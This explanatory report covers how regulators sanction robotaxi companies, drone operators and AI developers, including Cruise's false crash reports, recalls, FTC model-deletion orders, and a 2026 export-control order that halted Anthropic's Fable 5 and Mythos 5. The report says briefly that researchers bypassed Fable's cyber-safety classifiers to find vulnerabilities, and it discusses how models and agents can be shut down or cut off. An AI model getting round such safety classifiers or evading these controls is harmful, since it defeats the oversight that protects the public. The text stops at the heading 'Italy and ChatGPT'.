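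Critics also complain that the terms are too soft. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the 2019 Facebook settlement, and MPR News reported that some experts had expected the agency to fine Mark Zuckerberg personally or seriously limit his authority. The FTC could reply that it had obtained a record sum and new controls without the delay and risk of a trial. No one can know whether a court would have ordered more. A regulator can weaken this criticism by occasionally taking a case to trial, which shows other companies what they might face if they refuse to settle.

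The complaint about repeat offenders is harder to answer. EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* reports that its senior counsel, John Davisson, called Twitter's violation especially blatant because the company was "already under an FTC decree". That decree also made the $150 million fine possible. But a regulator that responds to a broken promise by accepting another one moves up the enforcement pyramid only if the second is much more demanding. Facebook's second order met that test, with a stronger assessor and a $5 billion penalty, but within four years the FTC accused the company of breaking it too.

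A better order would state in advance what a breach will cost. In a 2015 consent order with NHTSA, Takata, a manufacturer of defective airbags, agreed to pay $70 million, and another $130 million if it broke its commitments. Cruise's order had no stayed sanction like that second sum. If it had, NHTSA would also have needed a guarantee from General Motors, because a penalty does little to deter a robotaxi company that is about to close.

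## Sworn statements and personal liability

Almost every sanction against a driverless car company depends on information that the company holds. The car's logs and video show what the car did, but the company chooses which parts to extract and how to describe them. If the description is false, the DMV may leave a dangerous fleet on the road, and the reports due under a consent order may be worthless.

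Lying therefore needs a separate penalty from the crash. The Safety Act's civil fines are a poor penalty for lying because the cap for false reports is about a hundredth of the cap for defects. Criminal law can do more because it can also punish the person responsible for the lie.

### What a signature adds

Criminal failure to disclose is hard to prove against a company because the prosecutor has to show that the company had a duty to disclose the fact, that someone there knew it, and that the omission was deliberate. In a large company, the people who know the fact are often not the people who write to the regulator.

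A certification is a signed assurance that stated facts are true. A sworn statement adds an oath, though in the US a signature "under penalty of perjury" usually has the same effect. Either one gives prosecutors a fixed text, a date and a name. Investigators can compare the text with a self-driving car's video, but the video may not show whether the signer knew the text was false. A regulator can make it harder for signers to claim ignorance by requiring them to certify that they asked the engineers who had reviewed the data.

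How a regulator words its question matters as much as getting a signed answer. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied truthfully that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court reversed his perjury conviction because a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company could, without committing perjury, swear that its car stopped after hitting a pedestrian and omit that the car then started moving again.

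NHTSA's crash form left less room for that, because it also asked what had happened after the crash.

### Cruise's deferred prosecution agreement

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but put the case on hold while the company meets agreed terms. Cruise signed one in November 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the charge was giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

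Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. For three years, it also had to cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance program and report annually on its progress to the US Attorney's office. If it failed to fully meet any of these obligations, prosecutors could revive the charge.

The threat of prosecuting Cruise resembled the California DMV's stayed suspension of Tesla, and Cruise's admission would have left prosecutors with little to prove. But the threat was financially weak. Federal law generally caps a company's fine for a felony at $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is larger, and Cruise had already agreed to pay $500,000. A conviction would mainly have added a criminal record, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business less than four weeks after the agreement.

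Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* attributes the light punishment to Cruise's internal investigation and its offer to cooperate. Cruise had published its findings, shared some legally privileged documents and made witnesses available, and the employees it held responsible had left. Such leniency gives a company a reason to help investigators. But Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning that the government had opened an investigation, so the agreement does less to encourage honesty on the day of a crash.

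General Motors had also signed a deferred prosecution agreement nine years earlier, over a deadly defect in its ignition switches. It admitted failing to disclose the defect to its regulator and to customers, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The harm was far greater than in Cruise's case, which helps explain why GM paid so much more, but not why Cruise should report on its own progress when it had just admitted to a false report.

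### Poor judgment or intent

Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, shows that word of the dragging spread through the company, but its crash reports did not mention it. At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, an engineering director posted on an internal channel that the car had driven another one or two car lengths. When asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, he replied that he believed so. Luu notes that 77 employees were in the channel.

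Meanwhile, Cruise's chief executive cut a four-second clip that showed only the human-driven car hitting the woman. The government affairs team ordered a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car reached her. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that officials saw the four-second clip, and concluded on balance that they had not seen the 12-second one. But a forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had played to the DMV.

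The omissions in the written reports are harder to excuse, because a bad internet connection cannot explain them. Staff discussed the dragging that morning while preparing to brief NHTSA, but the report they sent in the afternoon left it out. On 11 October, a paralegal filed the follow-up report after checking for updates. That report again omitted the dragging because "no one told the paralegal these facts needed to be added".

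The law firm found no proof of an intent to mislead and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and a misunderstanding of a regulated company's duties to its regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that some of the employees who briefed regulators learned of the dragging "on the fly", while watching the video with them. But Quinn Emanuel's summary lists members of the briefing teams among those who already knew, though the two accounts could be about different people.

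Ten months later, Cruise admitted a charge that includes intent. This does not quite contradict Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, because the firm was judging the whole episode on the evidence it had reviewed so far, while the charge concerned a false record given to one agency. Cruise might have defeated the charge at trial, but a trial would have cost more than $500,000 and kept the crash in the news. Its admission is therefore weak evidence of what any particular employee intended.

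Prosecutors did not charge any Cruise executives. Several left the company after the crash, but no court decided what any of them had known. If NHTSA had required Cruise's head of safety to question the engineers and then certify the follow-up report, that person would have had a strong reason to find out about the dragging and include it.

### Sullivan and Vasquez

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer during the 2016 data breach that the company hid from the FTC. Hackers stole data on 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Sullivan had testified to the agency about Uber's security days before he learned of the breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they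 had taken no data.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Misprision means knowing about a felony, in this case the hackers', and taking steps to conceal it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

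On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to find a "nexus", or connection, between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025, holding that an earlier decision ruled out this requirement. When he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Justice Department agreed that the law requires a nexus but denied that his case raised the issue, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026).

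The nexus argument matters to other executives. Without a nexus requirement, prosecutors might more easily charge them with obstruction for an ordinary decision to keep quiet, just because an agency was investigating something else. The case against Sullivan was stronger, because the FTC was already asking about Uber's data security and the false agreements were an active step to hide the new breach.

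Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, had much less power than Sullivan. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). A judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

Fortune (2019) reported that an Arizona prosecutor had already found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Vasquez's inattention was a serious failing, but managers had decided how the braking worked, how many people sat in each car and how often anyone checked the recordings of operators.

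Vasquez's case shows the limits of personal liability more than the value of truthful reporting, because she was not accused of lying. It is easiest to prosecute someone whose own act can be tied to the harm. Vasquez was alone in the car, whereas several people had shaped Uber's testing program, and no single decision was obviously a crime. Prosecutors did charge Sullivan, a senior decision-maker, but not Uber's then chief executive. They charged no individual at Cruise.

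### Why a fine on the company may not be enough

An executive can gain from hiding a crash even when hiding it hurts the company. In the earlier example, an honest company has a 50 percent chance of a suspension that costs $40 million, while a company caught hiding the worst part of a crash gets a suspension that costs $400 million. Suppose the chance of discovery is 20 percent, and the executive deciding what to disclose owns 0.1 percent of the company and would lose a $2 million bonus in any suspension.

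| Decision | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything | $20 million | $1.02 million |
| Hide the worst part | $80 million | $480,000 |

The company should disclose, but the executive saves $540,000 on average by hiding. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, a personal penalty would have to exceed $2.7 million to remove that advantage. A fine like Sullivan's $50,000 would make almost no difference. The prospect of prison or the end of a career might, and the company cannot bear either on the executive's behalf. Requiring the company to claw back the executive's bonus after any concealment would also help, and it would not take a prosecution.

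### Britain's offenses

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offense for a company to give the regulator false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information when required to provide it. This applies to what the company submits to get its authorization and to its answers to later questions. The company has a defense if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

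The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for its information, and prosecutors can charge that person too. They can also charge a senior manager who consented to the offense or connived in it (knew about it and let it happen). A more serious offense, with a longer maximum prison sentence, applies when the false or missing information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone.

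Under such a law, the position of Cruise's paralegal would matter much less. The nominated individual would have to explain why the engineers' findings never reached the person filling in the form. Cruise's executives might still escape liability, because a manager who knew about the dragging but never looked at the crash report arguably did not connive in making a false report. A company could also nominate someone too junior to demand answers from the engineers, so the regulator should insist on a person with the authority to hold back a report until it is complete.

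These offenses are untested, because most of the British scheme is not yet in place.

### Would companies stop talking?

The main objection to personal liability is that fear of prosecution makes people say less. An engineer who might be prosecuted has good reason to let a lawyer write to the regulator, and the lawyer has good reason to include only what the form requires. The regulator then gets a report written to be defensible, perhaps too late to prevent the next crash. Cruise's engineers already dealt with the agencies through government affairs and legal staff, with poor results.

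Discussion inside the company could suffer too. At 3:45 a.m., the engineering director sent dozens of colleagues a quick, blunt warning, which is what a company needs after a crash. The message later established when Cruise knew about the dragging. If engineers learn that such messages end up in court, some will telephone instead, and others will wait to write until they are certain.

Aviation is the usual model for a different approach. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a report arrives within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no penalty for an inadvertent breach of its rules. Because reporting is safer than staying silent, people disclose errors that nobody else would have noticed.

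But this protection does not cover accidents or crimes, so a pilot can't avoid the consequences of a crash, or of lying about one, by filing a report with NASA. Punishment and openness therefore conflict less than they first appear to. A regulator can protect a company that reports a robotaxi's near miss with a road worker and still prosecute one that knowingly leaves the worst part of a crash out of a compulsory report.

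The difficult cases are reports that are wrong because the company's departments did not talk to each other. The regulator could deal with many of them by promising not to seek prosecution over an incomplete first report if the company corrected it by the tenth day, when a senior manager would have to certify the full account. An engineer could then pass on an uncertain finding without worrying that a mistake would lead to prosecution.

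That promise should only cover punishment. A company should still have to report a known danger immediately, and the regulator should remain free to suspend the fleet.

Aviation's confidentiality is harder to copy. Removing a name can conceal one pilot among thousands, but there are so few robotaxi companies that competitors could often guess which one had filed a report. A regulator would have to protect the company by limiting how anyone could use the report. Britain's Act partly separates safety investigation from blame. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong and reduce future risks, and it expressly excludes establishing blame from their role.

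## Seizure, recall and deletion

A regulator can learn about a hazard from an honest crash report, but somebody still has to remove it. Some sanctions act directly on the product. Police can seize a car or a drone, NHTSA can make a manufacturer repair a defect, and the FTC can require a company to destroy an AI model.

### Impounding a car

Less than two years after Uber put unpermitted self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets, the California Legislature's *AB 87* (2018) specifically authorized officers to tow vehicles that use autonomous technology without the required permit. Police officers and local employees who direct traffic or enforce parking rules can use this power, according to FindLaw's text of the towing law.

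Under the California Legislature's *AB516* (2019), the power extends to a car that keeps driving itself after its owner has received notice that the permit is suspended or revoked. The California DMV cited this clause when it suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit in October 2023. An officer who found a Cruise car driving itself the next day could have used the power because of the suspension alone, without having to decide whether the car was safe or had broken a traffic law.

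Impoundment therefore usually backs up another sanction, and used alone it would be a slow way to stop a fleet. Ten tow trucks, each removing one car an hour around the clock, would take about four days to clear 950 cars, which the company can stop with one instruction. The clause also doesn't let an officer stop a driverless car just to check whether it has a permit, so police depend on the DMV to tell them which companies have lost their permits.

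To get a car back, the owner must show current registration and a valid driver's license. The California Legislature also requires either a valid permit or a sworn statement to the DMV that the car will not drive itself. A suspended company can therefore get its car back and use it with a person driving, but whoever signs the statement risks prosecution if it is false.

The owner can contest the tow separately from the suspension. Under California's general towing rules, the police must send notice within 48 hours, and the owner then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The hearing must take place within 48 hours of the request, excluding weekends and holidays, and the officer who ordered the tow cannot preside. If there were no reasonable grounds for the tow, the agency pays for the towing and storage. Cruise had 60 days to ask the DMV for a hearing on the suspension itself, and police could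 have kept impounding its cars while it waited.

Police are not known to have impounded a driverless fleet. They had no occasion to use the power against Cruise, which parked its cars within hours. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn, they contacted the company to report a "glitch", according to Newsday. Waymo's permit was valid, so the clause gave police no grounds to tow the car.

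The power may still matter to a company considering defying an order. Uber kept driving for a week in 2016 while it argued about the definition of an autonomous vehicle. Under the 2018 law, police could have towed its cars on the first day, and Uber would have had to make that argument at a hearing while they were in storage.

### Seizing drones

Police seize drones far more often than cars because a drone fits in the trunk of a patrol car and can fly across a stadium long before a regulator could suspend the operator's license.

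Federal agencies got their main power over drones in 2018. The U.S. Code let the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) track a drone, warn its operator, jam or take over its controls, seize it and, if necessary, destroy it. They could do so only to protect certain sites and events. Any drone they seized became subject to forfeiture, which means the government could keep it permanently.

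That power was due to expire in September 2025. In December, Congress renewed it through 2028 by passing the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defense law, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two larger changes. Federal agencies can now act against a drone to enforce the law or protect the public, even when the drone threatens no protected site. State and local police and prison authorities can use similar powers against dangerous drones once the FBI has trained their staff.

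A joint rule from DHS and DOJ (2026), in effect since 1 July 2026, divides local powers over drones into two levels. An officer who passes an online course can track drones, warn their operators and confiscate a drone that is no longer flying. Jamming a drone, taking control of it or bringing it down requires a two-week residential course. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FBI's training center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July, so most police forces could not yet use these stronger powers.

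The rule is stricter about drones in the air because a falling drone can injure someone and a jamming signal can interfere with other aircraft. Before acting, the trained operator must reasonably conclude that this particular drone poses a current risk. Flying in closed airspace or ignoring a warning can support that conclusion. The operator must use the least disruptive method that works, and no superior can order the operator to act unless these conditions are met.

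Police must give federal agencies 30 days' notice of a counter-drone operation, except in emergencies. They must also alert air traffic control within about five minutes of switching on a system that can jam or bring down drones. Officers and agencies that knowingly skip these steps risk fines of up to $100,000 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

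The largest published set of drone seizures comes from the soccer World Cup in June and July 2026. Federal agencies seized more than 700 drones in the 11 American host cities, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). Reuters' *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026) reports that on match days the closed airspace extended three nautical miles from each stadium and up to 3,000 feet.

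The FBI seized 59 drones in Los Angeles over 39 days, according to ABC7's *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (2026). New York's police had seized almost 100 by early July, according to *NYPD Seizes Nearly 100 Drones During World Cup Security Push* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026) reports that officers in Kansas City detected 22 drones and seized 16 of them in the opening days of the tournament, and that the operators received at least five federal citations.

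The proportion of drones seized was lower nationally. Putman (2026), in *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, reports about 1,600 detected drones, so agents seized fewer than half. Some of the others may have turned back after a warning, which would count as a success.

These figures show that officers can find and seize many drones. They are weaker evidence of deterrence, because hundreds of people flew even after federal officials had told them to leave their drones at home. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026) describes most of the offenders as careless hobbyists taking photos and very few as malicious. The threat of seizure doesn't deter someone who doesn't know that the airspace is closed.

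The World Cup also provides little evidence about companies. A hobbyist who loses a drone may have nothing left to fly, while a delivery firm with 500 drones would lose 0.2 percent of its fleet. A $75,000 fine or the loss of its permission to fly would threaten the firm much more, though seizure would still end the dangerous flight.

### Getting a drone back

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, objects that the government is taking property from people who have not been convicted. It points out that agencies may profit from what they seize, which could lead officers to treat honest mistakes as violations. It also asks how many drones the FBI has returned, which the published totals do not show.

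Some of the ACLU's criticism goes too far. The rule requires local police to take the online course, though the ACLU says they need no certification to confiscate a drone. General federal forfeiture law also normally gives owners recourse besides a federal lawsuit, which the ACLU says is their only option. The government must notify the owner, who can file a claim. It must then return the property or prove its case in court, and an innocent owner has a defense. Drones taken by local police fall under the forfeiture law of their own jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power to Block Drone Risks*, so those owners' rights vary by place.

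In practice the protection may be worth little. A lawyer could easily cost more than a $500 drone, so an owner with a good case may give up.

Oversight is also weaker than it should be. The DHS and DOJ rule requires a report within 48 hours of a confiscation under the new powers, but it exempts confiscations that follow an operation limited to tracking and warning. Those could be the most common kind, since they require only the online course. Without reports, nobody can tell whether police are taking drones over trivial mistakes.

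Aviation law has an older form of seizure that suits companies better. Another section of the U.S. Code places a lien, a legal claim against property, on an aircraft whose owner has committed certain violations. The government can hold the aircraft until the owner pays the penalty or posts a bond, and federal law treats drones as aircraft. Seizure thus gives the government a way to collect a fine, which European regulators lacked against Clearview.

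### How a recall works

In a recall, the owner keeps the machine and the manufacturer repairs it. When a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days, then tell the owners and provide a free remedy.

NHTSA can also look for defects itself, using crash reports and complaints. If it finds one, it normally first asks the manufacturer for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency can publish an initial decision that a defect exists, hear the company's arguments, and then make a final decision and order the recall. The company can challenge the order in federal court, where the government has to prove the defect.

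Forcing a recall can take years. In April 2023, NHTSA asked ARC Automotive to recall about 67 million airbag inflators that could rupture and throw metal fragments at people in the car. ARC refused. In July 2024, after a public meeting and many written objections, the agency was still issuing a revised initial decision.

Most manufacturers agree to a recall long before one is ordered, because a public dispute over a deadly defect attracts lawsuits and worries customers. If a manufacturer refuses, its cars usually stay on the road while the dispute continues, so threatening to order a recall is weaker than threatening its permit.

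### Why a software repair is fast, and why the fault can return

A company can fix a software fault in every car by sending out one update wirelessly, whereas owners have to take a car with a faulty airbag to a garage, and many never do. Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks in June 2026. In December 2023, Tesla began sending new Autopilot warnings and controls to more than 2 million cars, most of which it did not own.

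A recall can reach almost every car quickly and still leave much of the danger in place. NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's remedy four months after the recall, following crashes involving cars that had already received it. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

A driving error can be harder to repair than a faulty bolt, which engineers can identify and replace, because the error often comes from an unusual combination of circumstances. A repair that handles the combinations in the company's tests may miss others. Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones again after the June repair. The company also recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had driven past school buses that were letting children on or off, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update.

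Later updates can also bring back an old fault. For example, a change that makes a car less hesitant in traffic may make it less cautious near cones. So the company has to repeat its old tests on each new version, long after the recall has formally ended.

Fleet growth can hide or cancel an improvement. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 work zones a month and wrongly enters one in 1,000 of them, or ten a month. An update that prevents 90 percent of these errors would cut the number to one. If the fleet then grew until it met 100,000 work zones a month, it would again wrongly enter ten, endangering as many work crews as before.

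A regulator could ask the company to report the number of errors per thousand work zones for a year after the update, along with the share of cars that have installed it. Without the error rate, the company can complete the recall by installing the update even if the fault persists.

### Deleting AI models

The FTC has borrowed from older law the idea of taking away the proceeds of a wrong. If a company builds a model from data it had no right to use, deleting only the data would let it keep most of the benefit. The agency first required a company to destroy algorithms in its 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and three later cases developed the remedy.

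| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after they had closed their accounts | The photos from closed accounts, facial data it had derived without consent, and models built with users' photos |
| WW International, 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' consent | The data, and models or algorithms built with it |
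| Rite Aid, 2023 | Its stores used facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images, and algorithms and other products built from them |

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was mainly about how it had used facial recognition. Staff followed or accused innocent customers after false matches, and the FTC alleged that the company had done too little to prevent this. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to instruct others that had received the images to delete them and anything they had built from them.

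Deletion gives the FTC a remedy when it cannot impose a fine. The agency could not fine Everalbum for a first violation of the general law against deception, but it could make the company delete the models. WW International had to delete models and also pay $1.5 million, because the children's privacy law allows fines for a first offense.

The FTC verified deletion mainly through sworn statements. Everalbum, for example, had 90 days to destroy its models and confirm this to the agency under penalty of perjury. The FTC can ask for records and question employees, but it can't search every laptop and backup for a copy. Catching a lie therefore depends on a colleague or a stray file revealing it.

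Deletion costs a company less once it has stopped relying on the model. Everalbum had closed its photo app before the settlement and renamed itself Paravision. It said that its latest facial recognition model used none of the app's photos. If so, it lost only older models. Suppose a model earns $500,000 a month and would take $5 million and six months to replace. If the company still depends on the model, a deletion order costs it $8 million, including $3 million in lost earnings. If the order arrives after three years, when the company has already moved to a new model, it costs almost nothing, and the company keeps the $18 million it earned from the old one.

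A company might also train the new model on the old one's answers and keep some of the benefit. The orders cover models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and the FTC could argue that this includes the new model. That would be hard to prove unless the company had kept records of how it trained the new model.

Appointees of both parties have supported the remedy. The FTC approved the Everalbum settlement unanimously under a Republican chairman, and in February 2024 it made Avast, a security software company, delete algorithms derived from customers' browsing histories. The agency still has this power, but the best-known orders all predate Andrew Ferguson's time as chairman, and it is unclear how readily the agency would seek another. Its decision to drop the order against Rytr doesn't resolve that question, because the case did not involve unlawfully collected data.

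Companies rarely discontinue a product after an AI incident. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 AI incidents recorded before December 2024. Only 4 percent ended with the company discontinuing a product or feature, while 51 percent led to some public communication by those responsible. The collection relies on news reports, so it may miss products that companies withdrew quietly. Still, a developer judging by this record would expect to make a public statement far more often than to lose its model.

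### When there is little to seize

A deletion order works only if the company that receives it controls every copy of the model. A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with access to those files can copy them to another server, so seizing one machine stops only the copy on that machine.

The company may not own the machine that runs its agent. Most businesses that use software agents rent space in a data center, where one server can hold many customers' work. Seizing that server could interrupt a hospital or shop unconnected to the case, while the agent restarts in another country. If the developer has published the model's weights, deleting its own copy does not affect copies that others have downloaded.

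A regulator therefore has to look for something the software needs to run. An agent usually depends on accounts with a model provider, a hosting company and perhaps a payment service. Each firm can close an account within minutes under its own contract, and a court with authority over the firm can often order it to. Closing accounts works well against a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Someone who has downloaded the weights needs no account with the developer, so the hosting company becomes the main point of control. However, a small model can run on a laptop without a hosting company.

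Courts have sometimes allowed officials to delete software directly. In April 2021, a federal court in Texas authorized the FBI to remove malicious programs that hackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers, without first asking the servers' owners. The FBI didn't fix the weakness that had let the hackers in, so the servers remained open to new attacks until their owners updated them. The FBI also knew where the files were and how to recognize them, whereas an AI model that somebody had renamed, altered and moved would be much harder to find.

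Large models also need advanced chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. The US requires licenses to export the most powerful chips to certain countries. That can keep a company from building a large data center, but it doesn't let anyone switch off chips the company has already installed.

Other controls are only proposals. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. These records would help a regulator find out who was running a dangerous system. Some researchers have suggested chips that stop working unless somebody renews their license. A regulator could then disable a data center remotely, but so could hackers who stole the renewal keys, and the millions of chips already in use could not be disabled this way.

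## Orders to halt AI models and software agents

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent, so these companies can cut off customers' access to the models at any time, much as Cruise could stop its whole fleet.

Other methods used on vehicle fleets are harder to apply to AI models and agents. Most models have no permit for a regulator to suspend. The DMV could ban Waymo's cars from freeways but allow them on other streets because the software tracks each car's location, while an AI developer may know little about who its users are. Stopping an agent also leaves its earlier payments, orders and messages in place, whereas a parked car does no further harm.

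### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities.

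The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic maintained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from letting any foreign national use two of its models without a license. The restriction covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

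The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. These letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

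The order was not based on an AI safety statute, because Congress has never passed one that lets the government halt a model. An executive order signed ten days earlier had set up a voluntary system for testing new models. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the executive order stated explicitly that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases because every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

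Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so others could check. The government published no comparable finding. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the order removed a serious danger or one of many tools with the same ability.

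The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

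By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to notify officials quickly about serious weaknesses.

### Judging the June order

Commerce issued the order three days after the release, whereas the California DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits after its crash. One drawback of acting so quickly was that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and the government took two weeks to exempt them.

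The legal basis was much weaker. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign national, including a Canadian lawyer using Fable to summarize a contract.

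It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

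Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away its technology, because a foreign company could send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because under the rules, giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

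A better argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be an export, because export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than it would justify banning all foreign users.

The conditions for return were unclear too. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had no published test to pass. It still got its models back in under three weeks, while Cruise never recovered its driverless permits. Both sides had reasons to hurry. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry. A small developer with less to offer in a negotiation might have waited much longer.

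The order probably made later threats more credible. Perez reports that later in June OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary testing system. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone.

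Doubts about the order's legality could weaken those threats. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little for the court to cancel.

### Why a restriction became a shutdown

Commerce had imposed a partial ban, which applied to foreign users and left Americans free to use the models. It became a global shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups.

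Suppose a complete shutdown would cost a developer and its customers $40 million a day. The government estimates a 2 percent chance that a weakness in the model will lead to attacks causing $1 billion of harm a day, so the expected harm is $20 million a day. A shutdown would then cost twice as much as the expected harm it prevented. If the developer could block only the risky kind of request, it would prevent most of that harm at a cost of $2 million a day.

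Before an emergency, a developer therefore needs a system for sorting its users or their requests. Sorting users by nationality works poorly because checking passports is slow and a hostile user can borrow an American's account. Sorting requests is closer to what the DMV did with Waymo because it targets the situation in which the fault causes harm. Anthropic's new classifier eventually sorted requests, but the company had to build it while the models were offline.

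### Italy and ChatGPT

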